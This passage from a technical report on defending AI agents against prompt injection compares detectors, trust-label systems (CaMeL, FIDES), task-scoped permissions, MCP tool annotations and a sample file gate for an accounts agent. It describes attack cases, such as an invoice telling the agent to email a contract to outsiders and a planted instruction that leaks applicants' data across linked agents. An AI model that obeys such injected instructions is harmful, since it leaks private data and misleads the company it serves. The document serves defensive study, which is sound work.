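| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of newly generated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 41.1% | 42.8% |
| PromptGuard | 55.0% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
| PIGuard | 30.0% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
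| ProtectAI | 5.0% | 8.9% | 5.6% |

PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks and most of the new ones, but the agent completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks with it running. With ProtectAI's detector, the agent completed almost none.

### The case for imperfect detection

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Such attacks may be common. The injections that Chen and colleagues collected from real websites succeeded on no more than 4% of tasks before any revision, which suggests that few of the people who wrote them had tested them on a current agent. Some attackers may choose another target if a detector forces them to study and rewrite an attack.

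A separate detector can also catch attacks that the agent's own model would recognise but follow anyway. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, in separate runs, to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page when classifying it. Models can evidently recognise an attack without resisting it, so a host can catch some of these attacks by having the model classify the content separately.

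Monitoring may be the strongest argument for using a detector. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts against a detector with 95% recall has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it, but is almost certain to trigger an alarm. If the company blocks the sender at the first alarm, the attacker gets through only if the first attempt escapes detection, a 5% chance. This improvement depends on someone recognising the real alarm among the hundred or so false ones that arrive the same day, and on the attacker not writing again from another address.

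## Using classifications to limit what the agent may do

If a detector misses an instruction in an invoice, the host can still refuse the tool call that the instruction leads the model to write. The rule for refusing should depend on something the attacker cannot change by rewording the text, such as where the file came from. The host can identify the invoice as coming from outside the company even if a classifier labels its text harmless.

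### Trust labels

A trust label records where data came from, and software copies the label to everything derived from that data. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted and untrusted. "Untrusted" means only that an outsider could have written or altered the data. When software combines several pieces of data, the result is only as trusted as its least trusted input.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, pair this label with a list of the people who may read the data. A combined result may go only to people who may read every input. Suppose the accounts agent is working with three values:

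| Value | Source | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly budget, £5,000 | The company's finance system | Trusted | Accounts, manager |
| Order value, £1,200 | The company's own purchase order | Trusted | Accounts, manager, supplier |
| Invoice total, £1,450 | The supplier's PDF | Untrusted | Accounts, manager, supplier |

The labels on anything the agent calculates follow from the table:

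- £5,000 − £1,200 = £3,800, the budget left after the order. Both inputs are trusted, so the result is too.
- £1,450 − £1,200 = £250, the amount by which the invoice exceeds the order. This is untrusted, because the supplier chose one of the numbers.
- £5,000 − £1,450 = £3,550, the budget left after the invoice. This is untrusted as well, and the supplier may not read it, because it would reveal the budget.

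Labels limit the agent when the host checks them before each tool call. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. A consequential call, such as a payment, is allowed only if the decision to make it and its inputs are labelled trusted. A call that sends data out is allowed only if every recipient may read the data. Under these rules, the agent could not schedule a payment of £1,450 without a person's approval, and it could not send the £3,550 figure to the supplier. The second rule would still let an injected instruction trigger an email, but only one containing data that every recipient may read.

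Once a language model has read the invoice, software cannot reliably tell which of the model's later words the invoice influenced, so the safe choice is to label everything the model writes from then on as untrusted. A single invoice would then prevent the agent from taking consequential actions for the rest of the conversation. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by keeping the invoice's text away from the model that chooses the actions.

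A host can also use a detector's verdict here, but only to add restrictions. If a clean verdict changed an invoice's label to trusted, every attack the detector missed would run with the agent's full permissions.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Researchers at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL around two language models, only one of which reads untrusted data. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works and how it builds on a design he proposed in 2023. If an employee asked for an email to the manager with the total of today's invoice, CaMeL would proceed like this:

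1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the invoice, extracts the total and sends it to the manager.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planning model never sees the invoice.
3. When the program needs the total, a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns a number.
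4. The interpreter records where that number came from and who may read it, and carries this record over to anything the program computes from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call, its inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses it.

A sentence in the invoice cannot add a call to this program, because the planning model finished writing the program before any software opened the file. The sentence can only influence the values the program uses. If the program took the recipient's address from the invoice, for example, the supplier could insert its own address. Willison's 2023 design had this weakness because it separated the two models but did not track data. CaMeL's policy for sending email can require a trusted recipient and have the host ask the user about any other address.

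The invoice's contents can also determine which of the program's existing branches runs. Suppose the program marks an invoice as ready if its total matches the order and holds it otherwise. A supplier who knows the order value can then get the invoice marked as ready by writing that total on it.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo simulations while completing about as many tasks as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger drop in task completion in systems where one agent delegates work to several others and each agent runs CaMeL separately. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred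 because the program could not add a step that turned out to be necessary once the data arrived.

On a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off the policy checks in step 5, so this reduction came entirely from separating planning from reading. Strong models may still need CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, but these attacks had fixed wording, and GPT-5.5 did much worse when Chen and colleagues revised their attacks after each failure. CaMeL keeps untrusted text out of the planning model however an attacker words it.

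CaMeL applies its policies to one call at a time, so a forbidden call near the end of a program fails only after the earlier calls have run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. Software called a model checker searches every possible path through a simplified version of the program for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of that path and can repair the program. The simplified version allows a loop to repeat any number of times, so the checker may reject some safe programs.

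### FIDES: hiding text from the planning model

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, does not require the complete plan in advance. The planning model chooses one action at a time, and the software hides untrusted text from it:

1. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each part with the label of the conversation so far.
2. If a part is less trusted than the conversation, FIDES stores it as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still read the trusted parts.
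3. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model extract something from it into a new variable. It can also inspect the variable directly, but the whole conversation then becomes untrusted.
4. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels on the decision to make the call and on its inputs, and refuses the call if they break a rule.

A rule can set different requirements for different inputs to the same call. For an email to the manager, FIDES can require a trusted recipient address while allowing untrusted text in the message. The design can also limit the quarantined model to yes-or-no answers, for instance on whether an email asks for a meeting. The sender can still influence the answer, but cannot use it to pass an instruction to the planning model. Costa and colleagues did not test such limits.

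They ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with an ordinary agent. The table gives the tasks completed when nobody was attacking, and the last row gives the number of successful attacks in a separate test:

| | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
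| Banking tasks | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging tasks | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The checks stopped the attacks in both agents. Hiding text did not add security in this test, but it raised the average share of tasks finished under the same rules from 42% to 50% across the four groups. Without checks, the average was 84%. When Costa and colleagues turned off the checks in FIDES, 21 attacks succeeded because the model could inspect a hidden text and then continue as usual.

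FIDES did badly on travel tasks partly because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are old, so FIDES might lose fewer tasks with a current model, as CaMeL did with the strongest models.

### Permissions that depend on the task

A host can also limit tool calls according to the task, without tracing where each value came from. Two systems from 2026 do this in different ways.

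*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses permissions that outlast their purpose. Its system, PORTICO, starts from a written contract that lists what a coding task needs. In one example, the agent can edit one source file from the start and request access to another when the work reaches it. PORTICO withdraws that access once the tests pass. The model cannot gain a permission that the contract lacks by explaining why it needs a file. An accounts agent could similarly get access to one contract file to confirm a price, and lose that access before opening the next invoice.

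Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. PORTICO refused all 10 attempts to use a permission after its purpose had ended, and the other system allowed all 10. This result follows from the systems' designs, so it confirms that withdrawal works but does not show how often an agent would misuse leftover access. Withdrawal also does not remove what the model has already read, so the contract's text would stay in the context window and the host would still need to control where the agent could send it.

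*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) judges each tool call by the task and the other calls made for it. Its rules might allow network access for a weather query but refuse it after the agent has read sensitive files. ToolGuardian also examines each tool before the agent can use it, because a tool's description may not mention everything the code does. In a test on 16 tools, half of them malicious versions of real open-source tools, it classified 14 correctly using their descriptions, their requests to the operating system and their effects in trial runs. Analysing the source code as well revealed more risky behaviour but led ToolGuardian to block more harmless tools.

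ToolGuardian correctly decided all 20 test scenarios for calls during a task, but so did two alternatives, including a language model that interpreted the same facts and policy. The scenarios were therefore too few or too easy to show which method is best. The results do support having rules about combinations of calls, since performance fell substantially when Ravindran and Deochake removed those rules and the rules that compare a tool's effects with its description.

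Both systems need someone to specify what each task requires. This is feasible for filing invoices, which is much the same every day, but would be harder for a general assistant that receives a new kind of request each time.

### Private data, untrusted content and egress

A separate rule should cover any agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and has a means of egress, which is any route by which data can leave the agent's environment. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can steal the private data by placing instructions in the untrusted content that cause the agent to send the data out.

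Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. An agent that reads hostile invoices cannot leak private data if it has no access to any or no way to send it out. An agent that cannot send anything may still do other harm, such as deleting files or altering a payment record.

The accounts agent has all three. The filesystem server can reach the company's contracts, strangers write the invoices, and the email server can send messages anywhere. The email server alone could provide all three, since a mailbox contains both confidential messages and messages from strangers. In a March 2026 blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mention a demonstration with a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code locally. They point out that attackers could exploit such a combination before MCP existed, but that MCP makes it easier to assemble because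 users routinely connect several servers in one session.

The risk therefore depends on the whole session rather than on any single tool. A tool that searches emails may be safe in a session where the agent has no way to send data out, and dangerous in one where it can also post to a website. Once the agent has read untrusted content, the host could block any call that could send data out, or ask a person to approve it. To apply this rule, the host has to know which tools read private data, which return untrusted content and which can send data out.

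### What MCP's tool annotations can tell a host

A server can describe its tools' behaviour in annotations, four of which are true-or-false hints about risk:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the server omits it | What a host might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True | Show a warning if true |
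| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Check its output for untrusted content if true |

The defaults are cautious, so a host that follows them will assume that a tool without annotations may be destructive and may interact with outsiders. According to the maintainers, many servers provide no annotations and some hosts do not fully apply the defaults.

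The server provides these hints, so the Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and a host that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run it without asking the user. A company that runs its own filesystem server has much better grounds for relying on that server's hints, though even an honest developer can set one wrongly.

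According to the March post, a host can use annotations from a trusted server to decide when to ask for confirmation, or combine them with other information in a rule, such as blocking open-world tools after the agent has accessed private data. The maintainers also say that annotations do not help the model resist an injected instruction and do not enforce anything. To guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, a company has to use network controls or a sandbox.

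The four hints also leave gaps. `openWorldHint` does not distinguish tools that read the web from tools that post to it, and no hint identifies private data. In March 2026, five proposals for new annotations or related features were open. One was a draft from GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity annotations, and others would mark secrets or unsafe output. The July 2026 specification has no such labels for the contents of a tool result, so a host that follows it has to assign its own trust labels to files.

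### A file gate for the accounts agent

A host could combine trust labels with checks on the file itself. The gate below is an illustration for the accounts agent and not a tested product:

1. Detect the file's type from its bytes, after the whole file has arrived.
2. Compare the result with the declared type. Refuse the file if the two conflict, and hold it for a person if the detector returns "unknown".
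3. Check whether the task permits this type. Filing invoices might require only PDFs, in which case the host refuses a spreadsheet even if its name is accurate.
4. Parse the file in a sandbox that has no network access or credentials and has limits on time, memory and output.
5. Inspect the structure and the extracted text for hidden content and embedded instructions. Hold the file if a check raises an alarm.
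6. Label the file, and everything derived from it, as untrusted because it came from outside. A clean result in step 5 does not change this.
7. Restrict the agent's tools until the task ends. The agent may do arithmetic in a sandbox without network access, move this file to a review folder and send a summary to the manager, whose address the host fills in. The host refuses every other call or asks a person about it.

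Step 7 assumes that the supplier may control the model once the model has read the invoice, so each permitted call must be acceptable even if the supplier chose its inputs. The agent can therefore no longer move an invoice into the folder of approved payments on its own. CaMeL or FIDES would allow more calls because, unlike step 7, they track which inputs came from the file. The host should also start a new conversation for each supplier's invoices, so that one supplier's text does not affect how the agent handles another's invoices.

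Here is how the gate would handle three invoices:

| Invoice | What the gate does | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| An honest PDF | Accepts it in steps 1–5 and restricts the agent in step 7 | A false alarm delays it |
| A script named `invoice.pdf` | Refuses it in step 2 | The sender disguises the script as a PDF |
| A valid PDF asking the agent to email a contract to an outside address, which the detector misses | Refuses the forbidden calls in step 7 | The summary to the manager contains false information |

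The host labels both the harmless PDF and the malicious one as untrusted because it cannot tell them apart. The agent can still read the invoice, check the arithmetic and report to the manager. However, the gate would also block a genuine request in the invoice, such as one to send a receipt to the supplier's new address.

The classifier identifies the second file as a script, which conflicts with its name. A sender who knew the classifier might change a few bytes so that the classifier reports a PDF, and the file would then reach step 4. The PDF parser would probably find no valid pages and return an error. A script can do harm only if a program runs it, so the host should keep rejected files out of every folder that the code interpreter can open.

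The third file passes every check on its type and contents. If the model follows the instruction and tries to read the contract, the host blocks the call because the task does not include that folder. If the contract's text were already in the conversation, the model might then try to email it to the outside address, and the host would block that too. The blocked calls would also suggest that something is wrong, since an agent filing invoices has no reason to request a contract. The host could report both calls to a person and hold any later files from the same sender.

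### Blocked tasks and approval fatigue

These restrictions also block work that employees want done. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as scheduling a payment. An employee who asks an agent to pay the bill in a PDF wants the PDF to determine the amount and payee, which the rules forbid. Labeling the employee's request as trusted does not solve this, because the amount and payee still come from the supplier.

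Asking a person to approve each forbidden call would let such tasks continue, but people may approve the extra requests out of habit. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier comparisons overstated the drawbacks of label-based defences because the defended agents had to work without any approvals, while the ordinary agents could take any action. In practice, many products ask the user before every consequential action, and labels can show that some of these requests are unnecessary.

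They tested this on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. An ordinary agent that asked before each consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without interrupting the user, and FIDES completed 50.1%. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, which tells the planning model about the labels and rules so that it can avoid forbidden calls, completed 59.1%. With the newer o4-mini, FIDES completed slightly more tasks than PRUDENTIA but needed about 37 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with about 19 for PRUDENTIA. These systems reduce interruptions only for companies that would otherwise require approval for every consequential action. A company that already lets its agent act freely would see more interruptions.

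PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. This reduces fatigue but makes a mistake more harmful, because the agent can follow instructions in an endorsed email without further checks. The ReadSecBench reviewers missed every malicious instruction, so a user who endorses a long document may well miss one too. Approving individual calls is more tedious, but the user sees the recipient and the attachment, which are easier to judge.

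### Labels lost between programs

A label protects the company only while it stays attached to the data. Since MCP does not record a file's origin, the host has to keep its own list of untrusted files, perhaps identifying each by a hash of its bytes. But converting the invoice to a spreadsheet would produce a file with a different hash, so the host would also have to label every file the agent creates after reading the invoice.

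Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read a database that contained a planted instruction, a coordinating agent put the summary into a message, and a third agent received that message as its user's request. The third agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction as trusted text and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

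Their solution gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the software refuses any instruction that contains data from a tool. No attack in their tests succeeded against this version. Its average task completion rate was a further 3.2 percentage points below that of separate CaMeL agents. It works for agents in a hierarchy, where each agent takes requests from a single parent.

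Even within one program, CaMeL's interpreter can miss some cases where one value depends on another. Suppose a program sets `approved` to true and changes it to false only if the invoice total exceeds the order. If the total doesn't exceed the order, the change never runs, so `approved` may keep its trusted label even though its value depends on what the supplier wrote. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version has the same flaw.

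### False answers that need no forbidden call

Labels do not show whether a statement is true. An invoice can lead the model to report the wrong total or omit a line item, and the agent then sends the manager a false summary through a call that every rule permits. Costa and colleagues did not count attacks that only changed the text of an answer as successes, so their count of zero does not mean that the agent's answers were correct. Liu and Ming's mismatched PDFs showed that such an attack does not need an instruction.

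The agent can also make mistakes that the rules allow when nobody is attacking. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if a transaction looked suspicious. The agent saw a large amount, which was trusted data, and changed the password without reading the transaction's description. FIDES allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

A host can at least show the manager which parts of a summary came from the supplier. For payments, the company can take the most dangerous detail, the supplier's bank account number, from its own records instead of the invoice. A false account number in the PDF would then not redirect the money, but a false total could still lead the company to overpay unless someone checked it against the order.
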